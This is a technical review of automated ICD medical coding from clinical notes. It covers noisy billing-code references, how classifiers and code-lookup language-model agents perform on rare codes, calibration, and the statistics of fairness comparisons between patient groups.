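Evidence annotation makes errors easier to find because anyone can check the passage that is supposed to justify a code. Motzfeldt and colleagues tested their system on MDACE for this reason, and *KREL* (2026) uses it alongside 500 MIMIC-IV notes with their recorded codes. Motzfeldt and colleagues also cite the high agreement between MDACE's coders, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But that figure comes from three charts, after the coders had discussed their differences. Before the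 discussion, alpha was 0.53, partly because the coders had highlighted different passages for the same code. MDACE is also too small to test rare codes individually, since its inpatient stays contain 918 different ICD-9 codes with fewer than four cases each on average.

Li and colleagues object that MDACE underestimates the performance of trained classifiers because its codes differ so much from the original ones. PLM-ICD's precision at 8 is 78% on MIMIC-III but 55% on MDACE. The drop could also mean that part of the 78% came from learning one hospital's coding habits. Li and colleagues' own dataset stays close to the recorded codes, so it is suitable for testing whether a classifier can identify the evidence for its predictions, but less useful for finding codes that the hospital should have recorded.

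Reviewing only the cases where a program and the record disagree takes less work. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026), a model picked out the pathology reports that a cancer registry needs. It seemed to miss 478 reports, but when the researchers read 30 of these, they found nothing reportable in 26. The four real misses were all rare cases. Of 30 supposed false alarms, nine were clearly reportable.

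Such a review cannot find errors that the program shares with the record. It also does little to find omitted rare codes, since a classifier that never predicts a code cannot flag the records that omit it. Gan and colleagues suggest using models to audit records by flagging the code they predict most confidently among those missing from the record, but those codes will mostly be common ones. A language model that can look up any code in the manuals is a more promising way to find candidates for a coder to check.

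Recent studies still use billing codes as the reference. Yock and colleagues do so in their 2026 comparison and acknowledge that noise in the codes makes the absolute F1 values uncertain. The noise can also affect the ranking, because PLM-ICD was trained on the same hospital's codes and the language models were not. HCC Buddy's *A new study graded an AI comorbidity reader against billing codes* (2026) describes a study that added a manual review. A language model looked for four conditions in 350 MIMIC-IV summaries and reached F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.95 against the billing codes. It agreed with the manual review in 96% to 97% of summaries for three conditions but in only 86% for high cholesterol and related disorders. Even the least common condition had a billing code in 29% of the summaries, so 350 were enough. A code that occurs once in 10,000 notes would probably not appear in a sample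 of that size.

For rare codes, it makes more sense to start from the recorded assignments. MIMIC-IV has about 49,000 assignments of codes that occur fewer than ten times. At five minutes each, a coder could check a random 400 of them against the notes in about 33 hours and estimate the share that the notes don't support to within five percentage points. Finding patients whose rare codes are missing would take a separate search of the notes for disease names.

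## How classifiers and language models perform on rare codes

Here, a reliable model is one that stays accurate across common and rare codes and is calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. A model can have either property without the other. If one note in 10,000 has a certain code and a classifier gives every note a score of 0.0001, the scores match the observed frequency but can't be used to identify the patient with that code.

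*CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026) tests four classifiers on the full set of ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV and reports the results by code frequency band. Accuracy falls steeply from common to rare codes in all four. The table gives their micro-F1 scores in percent.

| Training examples per code | Number of codes | PLM-CA | MSMN | GKI-ICD | CoLa-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 480 | 59.8 | 61.8 | 63.2 | 65.9 |
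| 101 to 500 | 1,067 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 46.6 | 49.8 |
| 51 to 100 | 960 | 27.3 | 35.4 | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| 11 to 50 | 3,906 | 15.3 | 27.2 | 30.3 | 35.9 |
| 1 to 10 | 19,532 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 |

PLM-CA resembles PLM-ICD and uses no outside knowledge about the codes. It almost never correctly predicts a code that has at most ten training examples. The other three classifiers use such knowledge and score higher, but even the best of them scores less than a third as high on the rarest codes as on the most common ones.

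### Why a trained classifier fails on rare codes

A classifier such as PLM-ICD has to learn each code's vectors u and w and its constant b from the training notes. For each note, training compares the code's score p with the label y, which is 1 if coders recorded the code and 0 if they did not. It changes b in proportion to y − p and w in proportion to (y − p)v, where v is the summary of the note for this code. The size of the change to u also depends on y − p.

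In the 110,441 training notes that Chen and colleagues use, a code with five positives has 110,436 negatives, about 22,000 for each positive. If the scores start near 0.5, one negative lowers the bias b about as much as one positive raises it, so the scores fall. The upward and downward pushes on b cancel only when the average score equals the code's frequency, which is 5 / 110,441 = 0.000045. If the classifier has learned nothing about the text by then, b is about −10. For a code that a fifth of all notes have, b would be about −1.4.

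A score passes a threshold of 0.45 only if the raw value w·v + b is above −0.2. The note's text must therefore contribute over 9.8 to the rare code's raw value, but just over 1.2 to the common code's.

But u and w hardly move toward the wording doctors use for the condition. Once the scores are close to zero, y − p is almost 0 for each negative note and almost 1 for each positive one, so the classifier can learn that wording almost only from the five positive notes. In 20 passes through the data, the rare code gets about 100 large corrections, while a code with 5,000 notes can get up to 100,000.

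The five notes may also share details by coincidence. If four of the five patients were on a ventilator, the classifier may give the word "ventilator" some of the weight it should give the name of the disease. Further training passes let it memorize the five notes, which won't help with a sixth patient whose doctor uses different words.

A classifier can rank the right notes highest for a rare code and still fail to assign it, if their scores reach only 0.1 and the threshold shared by all codes is higher. When the rare code is a variant of a common one, such as a hip fracture with delayed healing, the classifier is likely to assign the common code instead.

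### Descriptions and synonyms

Five notes are too few to learn u and w, so several classifiers compute these vectors from text about the code. *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* collects synonyms for each code from a medical thesaurus, Wikidata and Wikipedia, and keeps four that differ as much as possible. A language model turns each synonym into a vector q. The attention vector for a synonym is u = Aq, and the code's second vector is w = Bq̄, where q̄ is the average of the four synonym vectors. All codes share the matrices A and B, which are learned from every code recorded in the training notes, so a code with five notes benefits from what the classifier has learned about thousands of others.

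This classifier reached a macro-F1 of 30.5, compared with 26.6 for PLM-ICD, on a MIMIC-III benchmark that covers 3,681 ICD-9 codes and excludes the rarest. A version without the synonym mechanism scored 16.9, but it also lacked per-code attention, so the difference overstates the benefit of synonyms. Using four synonyms instead of one raised macro-F1 from 69.3 to 70.4 in a test on the 50 most frequent codes, which probably need synonyms least.

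Comparing scores by code frequency is more informative about rare codes. On the rarest ICD-10 codes, MSMN, which also uses synonyms, scores 9.5 and PLM-CA scores 2.3. On MIMIC-III, MSMN again scores higher on codes with at most ten examples (7.0 against 2.9), but lower in all four bands of more frequent codes. This pattern would be expected if outside knowledge matters most where examples are fewest, though the two classifiers differ in other ways too.

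But synonyms often add little to the official name. Chen and colleagues point out that two synonyms for "urea cycle disorder" are nearly identical and both contain "urea cycle metabolism". They instead had the language model GPT-4o write a longer description of each code, with typical symptoms, tests and complications. A discharge summary may mention high ammonia and vomiting several times but the name of the disorder only once.

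### Codes that occur together

Patients with a urea cycle disorder often also have acidosis, a common diagnosis with plenty of training notes. ProBias, the classifier that Chen and colleagues built, uses such pairs to improve the vectors of rare codes. For each rare code r and common code c, they calculate

P(c | r) = (training notes with both codes) / (training notes with r).

They sort these probabilities into ten ranges, and the classifier learns one number per range that raises or lowers the common code's influence on the rare one. Common codes that never occur with r do not influence it. Information flows only from common to rare codes, so the poorly trained vectors of rare codes do not degrade the others.

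ProBias has a macro-F1 of 7.7 on all 26,096 ICD-10 codes, against 6.3 for the best earlier classifiers in the comparison. Micro-F1 is almost unchanged, at 58.7 against 58.5. In tests of ProBias's separate parts on MIMIC-III, macro-F1 was 11.8 when information flowed both ways between common and rare codes, 12.4 when it flowed only from common to rare codes, 13.3 with the probabilities, and 14.2 with the descriptions from GPT-4o.

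The probabilities are uncertain for rare codes. If four of five patients with a disorder also have acidosis, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share is 38% to 96%. For a code with a single training note, every probability is 0 or 1. The method also assumes that the next patient resembles the earlier ones, so it should help least with a patient who has the rare disorder but none of the diagnoses that usually accompany it.

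### Several remedies in one classifier

CoLa-ICD combines outside knowledge and co-occurrence with a change to the training itself. Its developers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, write abbreviations and everyday phrases for each code, because a doctor may write "former smoker" where the classification has "history of tobacco use". To decide which codes to connect, they compare how often two codes occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

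PPMI(i, j) = max(log(P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))), 0).

High blood pressure is so common that it occurs with almost everything, so its value for most codes is close to zero. If a code appears in 1% of all notes but in half of the notes with code j, the ratio is 50 and the value is 3.9. CoLa-ICD connects each code to the ten codes with the highest values.

This measure can be misleading for the rarest codes. If two codes each occur only once among 110,441 notes, and in the same note, their value is log(110,441) = 11.6, the highest possible, even though one patient is no evidence that the conditions are related.

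The change to training addresses confusion between similar codes. For each recorded code, the classifier extracts a vector f from the relevant words in the note. Training pulls f toward the vector p of the recorded code and pushes it away from those of 128 wrong codes, about 30% of which are the wrong codes most similar to f. The penalty is

−log(exp(sim(f, p) / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(sim(f, pⱼ) / 0.1)),

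where sim is a similarity between −1 and 1 and the sum covers the recorded and the wrong codes. If the right code has a similarity of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.5, the division by 0.1 turns this small lead into a ratio of e⁶ to e⁵, or 2.7 to 1. The penalty keeps falling as the lead grows, so training continues to separate the two codes.

On ICD-10 codes with at most ten training examples, CoLa-ICD has a micro-F1 of 20.4. This falls to 15.5 without the outside knowledge, 17.3 without the extra penalty and 18.1 without the co-occurrence graph. Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the classifier relies on the relevant words. Deleting the five word fragments with the most attention lowered a rare code's score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.037 for five random fragments. CoLa-ICD also scores highest in every other frequency band, so the gain on rare codes did not lower accuracy elsewhere.

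### More notes, real and invented

MIMIC has about 262,000 discharge summaries with ICD-9 codes, more than twice as many as with ICD-10 codes, though some stays may be in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Liu and Nguyen made these older notes usable for ICD-10 with a classifier that computes a code's vectors from its description. The classifier can therefore train on codes from either version without a table that converts one into the other. Such a table would be of limited use because only 24.3% of ICD-9 codes have an exact match in ICD-10.

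Micro-F1 rose from 8.4 to 10.7 on rare ICD-10 codes and from 7.2 to 10.9 on rare ICD-9 codes. Liu and Nguyen suspect that the classifier learns how doctors write about a condition, regardless of which code it has, but they did not test this.

On the 7,942 more frequent ICD-10 codes, their classifier beats PLM-ICD by nine points in macro-F1, and about seven of those points come from its design, which includes the description encoder. It reached 27.9 with ICD-10 notes alone, and adding the older ICD-9 notes raised the score by only two points. It has 37 million parameters, against PLM-ICD's 137 million.

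A language model can write synthetic notes for codes that have few or no real ones. Falis, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?*, chose 114 ICD-10 codes with fewer than 100 training notes, including 16 with none. They copied real patients' code lists until each rare code appeared in about 100 lists, randomly dropping a few unrelated codes from the copies for variety. For the 16 codes with no notes, they took the list of a patient with a closely related code and replaced that code with the unseen one. GPT-3.5 then wrote a discharge summary for each of the 9,606 lists.

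Falis and colleagues trained three older classifiers with and without these notes. With them, macro-F1 on the 114 codes rose from 6.6 to 11.9 for one classifier, from 13.9 to 17.7 for another, and only from 14.5 to 15.0 for the third, whose micro-F1 on these codes fell. Micro-F1 on the full code set dropped slightly for all three. The classifiers correctly predicted only one of the unseen codes, for a type of jaw fracture, and did so only once.

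Four clinicians rated the invented notes, and their ratings help to explain the modest gains. They gave the notes 4.5 out of 5 for describing the rare conditions correctly, but only 2.2 for acceptability in clinical use, compared with 4.6 for real notes. GPT-3.5 tended to copy the official descriptions, as in "anaemia, which was unspecified". A classifier can learn a disease's official name from such a note, but not the many other ways doctors refer to it.

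In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3-70B on synthetic notes, which raised its F1 from 18 to 70 on other synthetic notes. When clinical experts checked the labels of 100 such notes, the model's F1 against the labels they accepted was only 44, with a recall of 86% and a precision of 32%. The drop may be partly because the model had learned to reproduce the kinds of labels that the experts rejected. Scores for infrequent categories varied widely. Cook and colleagues, who work for Veradigm and Snowflake, did not test the model on real notes, so the result is weak evidence about rare codes in a hospital.

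### Training language models to write codes

A language model can also read the note and write out the codes as text. Without special training, small models do this very badly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, tested two with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters on the MIMIC-IV benchmark that leaves out the rarest codes. No prompt gave a micro-F1 above 3.0. They then trained the models in three stages:

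| Training stage | Micro-F1, larger model | Macro-F1, larger model | Micro-F1, smaller model | Macro-F1, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of notes with their codes | 52.0 | 20.0 | 49.5 | 11.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.6 | 20.6 | 53.3 | 10.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 58.7 | 21.2 | 53.8 | 12.3 |

PLM-ICD, trained on the same notes, reached a micro-F1 of 59.6 and a macro-F1 of 23.7. The larger model nearly matched it on micro-F1 but was further behind on macro-F1.

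In the second stage, the model generates several code lists for each note, and training makes the lists with an above-average F1 more likely. This reward can discourage rare codes. The best threshold for including a code is half of the F1, so a model with an F1 of 0.6 has a threshold of 30% and scores better, on average, if it leaves out a rare code to which it assigns a 20% probability. The smaller model's micro-F1 rose while its macro-F1 fell, which fits this explanation, but on MIMIC-III both scores rose for both models.

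The hints in the third stage are meant to counter such omissions. Wang and colleagues recorded which codes the model missed in each training note and showed it some of them in the next round, favoring infrequent codes. This helped a little. They attribute the remaining gap to the model writing codes instead of scoring them. A classifier gives every code a score, however low, while a model that writes a list can finish without evaluating a rare code. Larger models may behave differently, and the benchmark excludes the rarest codes, so the study cannot show whether these findings apply to them.

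### Looking codes up

A language model can search the coding manuals instead of relying on a vector for each code or on having memorized the codes. Yock and colleagues compared two systems that do this with PLM-ICD on 150 MIMIC-IV notes, counting codes with at most 100 training examples as rare. One system, CodeSeeker from Motzfeldt and colleagues, processes every note in the same stages. The other is an agent, a language model that chooses its own steps. It can search the Alphabetic Index, the Tabular List and the guidelines, as well as special tables for drugs, tumors and external causes.

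The table shows micro-F1 with 95% intervals for all codes and for a separate sample of 153 notes with codes for injuries and their external causes.

| System | Rare codes | Common codes | Rare injury and cause codes | Common injury and cause codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 (0.17–0.28) | 0.656 (0.63–0.68) | 0.256 (0.20–0.31) | 0.435 (0.36–0.51) |
| CodeSeeker, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 (0.50–0.61) | 0.607 (0.58–0.63) | 0.010 (0.00–0.03) | 0.013 (0.00–0.04) |
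| CodeSeeker, GPT-5.2 | 0.341 (0.26–0.42) | 0.436 (0.40–0.47) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 (0.30–0.41) | 0.577 (0.55–0.60) | 0.276 (0.22–0.33) | 0.280 (0.21–0.35) |
| Agent, GPT-5.2 | 0.329 (0.27–0.39) | 0.538 (0.51–0.57) | 0.190 (0.13–0.25) | 0.265 (0.19–0.34) |
| Agent, Mistral Large 3 | 0.209 (0.17–0.25) | 0.485 (0.45–0.52) | 0.156 (0.11–0.20) | 0.186 (0.13–0.25) |

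CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 finds rare codes far better than PLM-ICD. Its score is only 0.05 lower on rare codes than on common ones, while PLM-ICD's is 0.43 lower. An agent's performance on rare codes depends heavily on its language model. With GPT-5.2, CodeSeeker's score is 0.22 lower on rare codes than on common ones, and an agent with a weaker model does no better on rare codes than PLM-ICD.

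CodeSeeker fails almost completely on injuries and external causes. Yock and colleagues attribute this to its fixed search, which does not retrieve the codes for the cause and place of an accident that must accompany an injury code. This plausibly explains why it misses those codes, but less convincingly why it misses the injuries themselves, which the Alphabetic Index lists. A system that omitted the seventh character would also score zero on most injury codes. Yock and colleagues traced the codes their own agent missed but not those CodeSeeker missed, so the cause remains uncertain. PLM-ICD, which does not look up codes, scores best on common injury and cause codes and about the same as the best agent on rare ones.

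All of these notes come from one hospital, and the reference answers are its billing codes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 have both been superseded, and the failure on injuries may be specific to one version of one system. But it will probably remain true that searching the manuals can make accuracy depend much less on the number of training notes.

PLM-ICD can connect the words "struck by a turtle" with W59.22 only if it was trained on enough notes with that code. A language model has already learned what the words mean from other text, and it can look up the code in the Alphabetic Index, which has an entry for a turtle strike just as it has one for a fall. The model still has to choose a good search term and pick the right result, but neither task depends directly on how many Boston patients had the accident.

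Yock and colleagues tested how much the manuals contribute by removing the agent's tools, so the model had to write codes from memory. Claude Opus 4.6's score on rare codes fell from 0.354 to 0.182 (interval 0.15 to 0.21), while its score on common codes fell only from 0.577 to 0.498. Two other models also lost about half their score on rare codes, and one of them did slightly better on common codes without the tools.

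Without the tools, Claude Opus 4.6 lost more precision than recall on rare codes. Precision fell from 32% to 13%, and recall fell from 40% to 32%. These figures imply that the model predicted about 290 rare codes with the tools, 93 of them correctly, and about 590 without them, 75 of them correctly. So the model can produce many correct rare codes from memory, but it also produces many wrong ones. The scoring contributes to the drop in precision, because a predicted code that never occurs in the training notes counts as rare, and presumably so does a code that the model made up.

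### The errors that remain

An agent that looks codes up can fail to search for the right thing. Of the injury and external-cause codes that the agents missed, between 66% and 86%, depending on the type of code, never appeared in any search result. Codes for the place of an accident are a typical example, because the guidelines call for them but the note may contain nothing that would prompt a search. Errors in the final characters, after the agent had found the right base code, accounted for at most 3% of the misses.

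A model can also find the right code but not submit it. Claude Opus 4.6 came across 59% of the recorded rare codes but submitted only 40%. Per note, it saw about 450 candidate codes and submitted about 12, of which seven matched the record. The agents had checked between 74% and 95% of their wrong codes in the Tabular List before submitting them, so checking did little to prevent errors. An entry in the list can confirm that a code exists and what it means, but not whether the condition mattered enough during the patient's stay to be coded.

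One note shows how debatable that last judgment can be. The doctors could not decide whether a patient with abdominal pain had an inflamed colon or appendicitis. The agent consulted the guideline on uncertain diagnoses and correctly assigned codes for both. It also added a code for sleep apnea, which the note lists as an existing condition but the hospital's coders had not recorded. Precision for the note was therefore 67%, although Yock and colleagues consider the extra code defensible.

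Combining the two approaches by giving the agent PLM-ICD's suggestions helped only one of the two models tested. GPT-5.2, which had searched too little on its own, did better on rare codes with the suggestions. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse because it made 31% fewer searches in the index and instead checked the suggestions, which favor common codes. Both models did worse on rare injury and cause codes with the suggestions.

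*Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues, November 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, on the much easier task of assigning codes to 1,511 short diagnosis phrases in Russian. Without any training examples or list of candidates, the model named the right three-character category for 81.0% of the phrases, compared with 74.3% for a trained classifier. A combined system reached 83.2%. In that system, the classifier proposed ten categories, and another language model helped to choose among them in about a third of cases.

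The classifier's ten proposals included the right category for 93.1% of the phrases, so the combined system could not have got the other 6.9% right. Kopanichuk and colleagues found that their classifier predicts common groups of codes too often and rare ones too seldom, but they compared only the first letter of the code. Their study shows that newer models can name a diagnosis category well from a short phrase. It is still unclear how well such models find complete rare codes in a full discharge summary.

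### Calibration by frequency

Calibrated scores would help estimate how often a code occurs, even if a classifier cannot reliably assign that code to individual patients. Suppose 100 notes each have a score of 0.05 for a rare disorder. None would pass a normal threshold, so counting predictions gives zero cases. If the scores are calibrated, their sum gives the right estimate of five. *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* tested this idea on groups of MIMIC-III notes. For one classifier, adding up the scores instead of counting predictions reduced the average error in a code's estimated frequency by 40%.

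The usual measure of calibration sorts the notes into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of positives:

Calibration error = Σ (share of notes in the bin) × |average score − share of positives|.

By this measure, rare codes seem to be the best calibrated. The same classifier's average error is 0.00018 for the tenth of codes with the fewest training examples and 0.0068 for the tenth with the most.

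That comparison is misleading because the error should be judged relative to how often the code occurs. The rarest codes in this benchmark appear in about ten of 52,700 notes, a frequency of 0.00019. A classifier that gave every note a score of zero for such a code would have a calibration error equal to that frequency, so an error of 0.00018 is hardly better than ignoring the code. If the most frequent tenth of codes accounts for 12 of the 16 codes on an average note, each of these 368 codes would occur in 3.3% of notes on average, and an error of 0.0068 would be only about a fifth of that frequency.

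A better test would pool the codes in a band and leave out the many notes with scores near zero. If the scores are well calibrated, coders should have recorded the code in about 30% of the pairs of a note and a rare code that score between 0.25 and 0.35. A single code with five test positives can't provide enough of these pairs, but thousands of rare codes together might. The published figures average the errors for individual codes, so they don't show whether the pooled scores are well calibrated.

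Correcting the scores separately for each code is difficult for the same reason as tuning a threshold for each code. *Automated Clinical Coding for Outpatient Departments* (2023) adjusted each code's scores to match the frequencies in a set of held-out notes. The calibration error fell for 73% of the codes, but only from 0.00083 to 0.00076 on average, and the predictions became less accurate. If a rare code is not assigned to any of the held-out notes, this method sets all of its scores to zero, so the classifier can never predict it.

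The agents that do better on rare codes return a list of codes without scores, so there is nothing to calibrate and no threshold to lower. Yock and colleagues suggest using the order in which an agent finds its codes instead, because the correct ones tend to come earlier. For Claude Opus 4.6, a correct code came before a wrong one in about 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. That signal is far too weak for a hospital that wants human coders to check only the doubtful codes.

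## What a fair comparison between patient groups requires

Researchers who compare a coding program's accuracy between patient groups, such as women and men, first have to decide what should be equal. The number of codes per patient is a poor choice because some diseases are more common in some groups. For a similar reason, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, compare error rates rather than approval rates for software that helps insurers decide whether to cover a treatment. Approval rates can differ between groups for sound medical reasons.

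### Four standards and the harms behind them

| Standard | What must be equal between groups | Harm if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Equal recall per code | Among patients with the code, the share for whom the program predicts it | More missed diagnoses in one group, and statistics that undercount its diseases |
| Equal false positives per code | Among patients without the code, the share for whom the program predicts it | More diagnoses in one group that its patients do not have, and wrong bills |
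| Equal average accuracy per patient | The average score for a patient's whole set of codes, such as sample-averaged F1 | Less reliable records for one group overall |
| Equal calibration | Among notes with the same score, the share that have the code | Biased disease counts, and human checks aimed at the wrong notes |

Let Y be 1 if a note has the code, Ŷ be 1 if the program predicts it, S be the program's score and A be the patient's group. The first standard requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) to be the same in every group, and the second requires the same of P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A). Together they are called "equalized odds". Equal calibration requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) to be the same in every group for each score s. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) call this "sufficiency" in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*.

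The right standard depends on what the hospital does with the model's output. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, choose a measure according to which error does more damage. They prioritize avoiding missed cases for a sepsis alert, and calibration for a risk of death that doctors read as a probability. By the same reasoning, a registry that searches for patients with a disease needs equal recall across patient groups. A hospital that submits codes without a human check must also consider false positives.

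A program often can't meet all the standards at once. Suppose notes that mention a condition clearly get a score of 0.9, notes that mention it vaguely get 0.3, and both scores are calibrated in both groups. With a threshold of 0.5, the program assigns the code only to the clear notes. One group has 100 clear and 100 vague notes, so 90 + 30 = 120 patients have the condition. The program finds 90 of them, a recall of 75%. The other group has 50 clear and 300 vague notes, so 45 + 90 = 135 patients have the condition. The program finds 45 of them, a recall of 33%.

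Pfohl and colleagues show that this problem remains even with unlimited data and the best possible model, so unequal recall alone does not prove that developers built the model badly. Conversely, if doctors describe a condition the same way in both groups but one group has it more often, a model that ignores group membership has equal recall and equal false positive rates but unequal calibration.

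F1 depends on how common a code is, which complicates comparisons between patient groups. Suppose a program has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. If 100 patients in the first group and 10 in the second have the code, F1 is 0.85 in the first group and 0.57 in the second, even though recall and the false positive rate are equal across the groups.

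A patient's score also depends on how many codes the patient has. In *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that, of the 100 most frequent codes in MIMIC-IV, white men have 6.2 on average and Asian women 3.9. A program that had a 95% chance of finding each code, independently of the others, and never added a wrong one would get every code right for 81% of patients with four codes but 74% of those with six.

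### The case-mix dispute

Suppose a program has a recall of 0.9 on common codes and 0.2 on rare codes, whichever group a patient belongs to. In group A, 80% of the recorded codes are common. In group B, only 60% are. Overall recall is then

Group A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Group B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

On one reading, this 14-point gap is not bias, because two patients with the same diagnosis have the same chance of getting the right code whichever group they belong to. Forcing the overall figures to be equal could even do harm. They would be equal at 0.62 if recall on common codes in group A fell from 0.9 to 0.725, which would help nobody in group B.

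The other reading is that the program is unfair because it misses 38% of the diagnoses in group B, compared with 24% in group A. Patients in group B bear the consequences whatever the cause. A code can also be rare because developers trained the program at a hospital that treats few of the patients who have the disease. Suppose a disease affects 1% of a group and almost nobody else. If the group makes up 3% of a hospital's patients, 110,000 training notes contain about 33 examples. If it makes up 30%, they contain about 330.

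Both readings are correct. The first shows whether the program handles the same diagnosis differently in different groups, and the second shows which patients its errors affect. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. In this example, a special threshold for group B would be the wrong one, because the program has poor recall on rare codes in both groups. Better recall on those codes would help group B most.

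To separate the two questions, researchers can standardize the groups to a shared case mix. They measure recall R for each code c in each group g, then average with the same weights w for every group:

Standardized recall of group g = Σ_c w_c × R_cg.

If common codes are weighted 70% and rare ones 30%, both groups get 0.69 and the gap disappears. Pfohl and colleagues use a related method that reweights the whole population to match one group and compares the result with that group's actual score. Selvaraj and colleagues use a regression that adjusts for which of 27 medical guidelines applied to a case. A coding study could similarly adjust for the code.

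Standardizing hides the 14-point gap and the harm it represents. It can also make a badly trained model look fair. Pfohl and colleagues warn that such adjustments cannot distinguish errors that even the best possible model would make from errors caused by having too few examples of a group. A recall of 0.2 might reflect vague notes or a developer's failure to collect data, and the standardized figures would be the same in either case. Codes that occur in only one group are excluded from the comparison because the other group has no recall for them.

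If the gap between groups differs from code to code, the choice of weights can change which group scores higher. Suppose recall on common and rare codes is 0.9 and 0.2 in group A, but 0.8 and 0.4 in group B. If common codes get 90% of the weight, group A leads by 0.83 to 0.76. If they get 60%, group B leads by 0.64 to 0.62. Researchers should therefore report the unadjusted gap, the standardized gap and the weights. Pfohl and colleagues likewise recommend using adjusted comparisons alongside unadjusted ones.

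### How quickly the cases run out

Elevated white blood cell count (D72.829), the least frequent of the 50 codes in Sved and Lu's test, appears in 9,435 MIMIC-IV admissions. Jones and colleagues put 10% of the notes in their test set, and Asian patients account for 3.15% of that set. If Asian patients have the code as often as everyone else, the test set contains about 30 positive examples from them (9,435 × 0.10 × 0.0315).

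Now suppose recall is 70% among all other patients, a group so large that its recall is practically known. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need this many positives from the smaller group:

n = (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 172.

A slightly different approximation gives 188. If the comparison group is no larger than the group of interest, each needs about 356 positives. With 30 positives, a test would detect the ten-point fall only about one time in five. For an 80% chance of detection, recall would have to drop from 70% to about 46%.

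A code would need to appear in about 57,000 admissions, or roughly one in six discharge summaries, for the Asian patients to have 180 test positives. Few codes are that common. There are only 122,278 ICD-10 notes, so a test set of one tenth would include about 385 from Asian patients if their share were the same. A code would have to appear in nearly half of those 385 notes to reach 180 positives, but the most frequent code that Jones and colleagues list appears in 39%.

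A code with ten cases in the whole dataset is expected to have one positive case in the test set, of which a group with a 3.15% share would contribute 0.03 on average. There is a 73% chance that none of the ten cases comes from this group. Researchers would need about 5,700 times as much data to expect 180 test positives from this group.

If a group is very small, even the worst possible result is inconclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for the share of negative predictions in a group, and the same idea works for recall. Suppose recall on a code is 20% in the comparison group. A program that is equally good for the small group would miss all of 13 positives with a probability of 0.8¹³, or 5.5%. With 14 positives, the probability falls below 5%. So with fewer than 14 positives, even a one-sided test at the 5% level can't show that the group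 has lower recall, even if the program misses them all.

A result of "no significant difference" means little unless the number of cases is also reported. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, the largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 percentage points and was not significant for any of 16 diseases. The smallest age group had about 30 positive cases, and they calculate that the smallest gap detectable with that number is 33 points. They conclude that such an audit cannot distinguish between no disparity and too little data to detect one.

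Showing that two groups are about equal takes even more cases. Selvaraj and colleagues set a tolerance of five percentage points in advance and conclude there is no meaningful difference only if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies within it. If the interval extends beyond the tolerance, they call the result inconclusive. Their samples were too small for a conclusion about race and ethnicity. If recall is 70% in both groups and the comparison group is very large, this rule requires at least 323 positives from the smaller group, even when the measured gap is zero.

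Comparing several groups creates the opposite danger of finding gaps that do not exist. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, point out that the measured gap between the best and worst groups is above zero even if a model is equally good for all of them. With five groups of 30 positives each and a true recall of 70% in every group, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured recall is about 19 points. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate the gap due to chance by resampling patients, keeping each patient's images together. A coding study should likewise keep each patient's stays together.

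### Macro-F1 in a small group

Macro-F1 is especially unreliable for comparing groups because many codes never occur in a small group's test notes. The usual ways of handling such codes can create a gap in favor of either group.

Suppose a program has an F1 of 0.8 on each of 40 common codes and 0.3 on each of 60 rare codes, and is equally good for a large and a small patient group. All 100 codes occur in the large group, so its macro-F1 is 0.50. Only the 40 common codes occur in the small group. If researchers count the absent codes as zero, the small group's macro-F1 is 0.32 and the program seems biased against it. If they leave the absent codes out, the small group's macro-F1 is 0.80 and the program seems to favor it.

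Researchers can avoid this by averaging over the same codes in both groups and requiring a minimum number of positives for each code in each group. But the minimum removes most rare codes, including any that occur mainly in one group. The comparison is then valid only for common codes.

### When the records are less complete for one group

All these comparisons use the recorded codes as the correct answers. If coders miss more diagnoses in one group, the comparison can be misleading even with many cases. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a condition, and the program finds 80 in each with no false alarms. Coders recorded 95 of the cases in group A but only 70 in group B. If the coders' omissions are unrelated to the program's, measured recall is 80% in both groups, but measured precision is 95% in group A and 70% in group B, because more of the program's correct predictions in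 group B count as errors.

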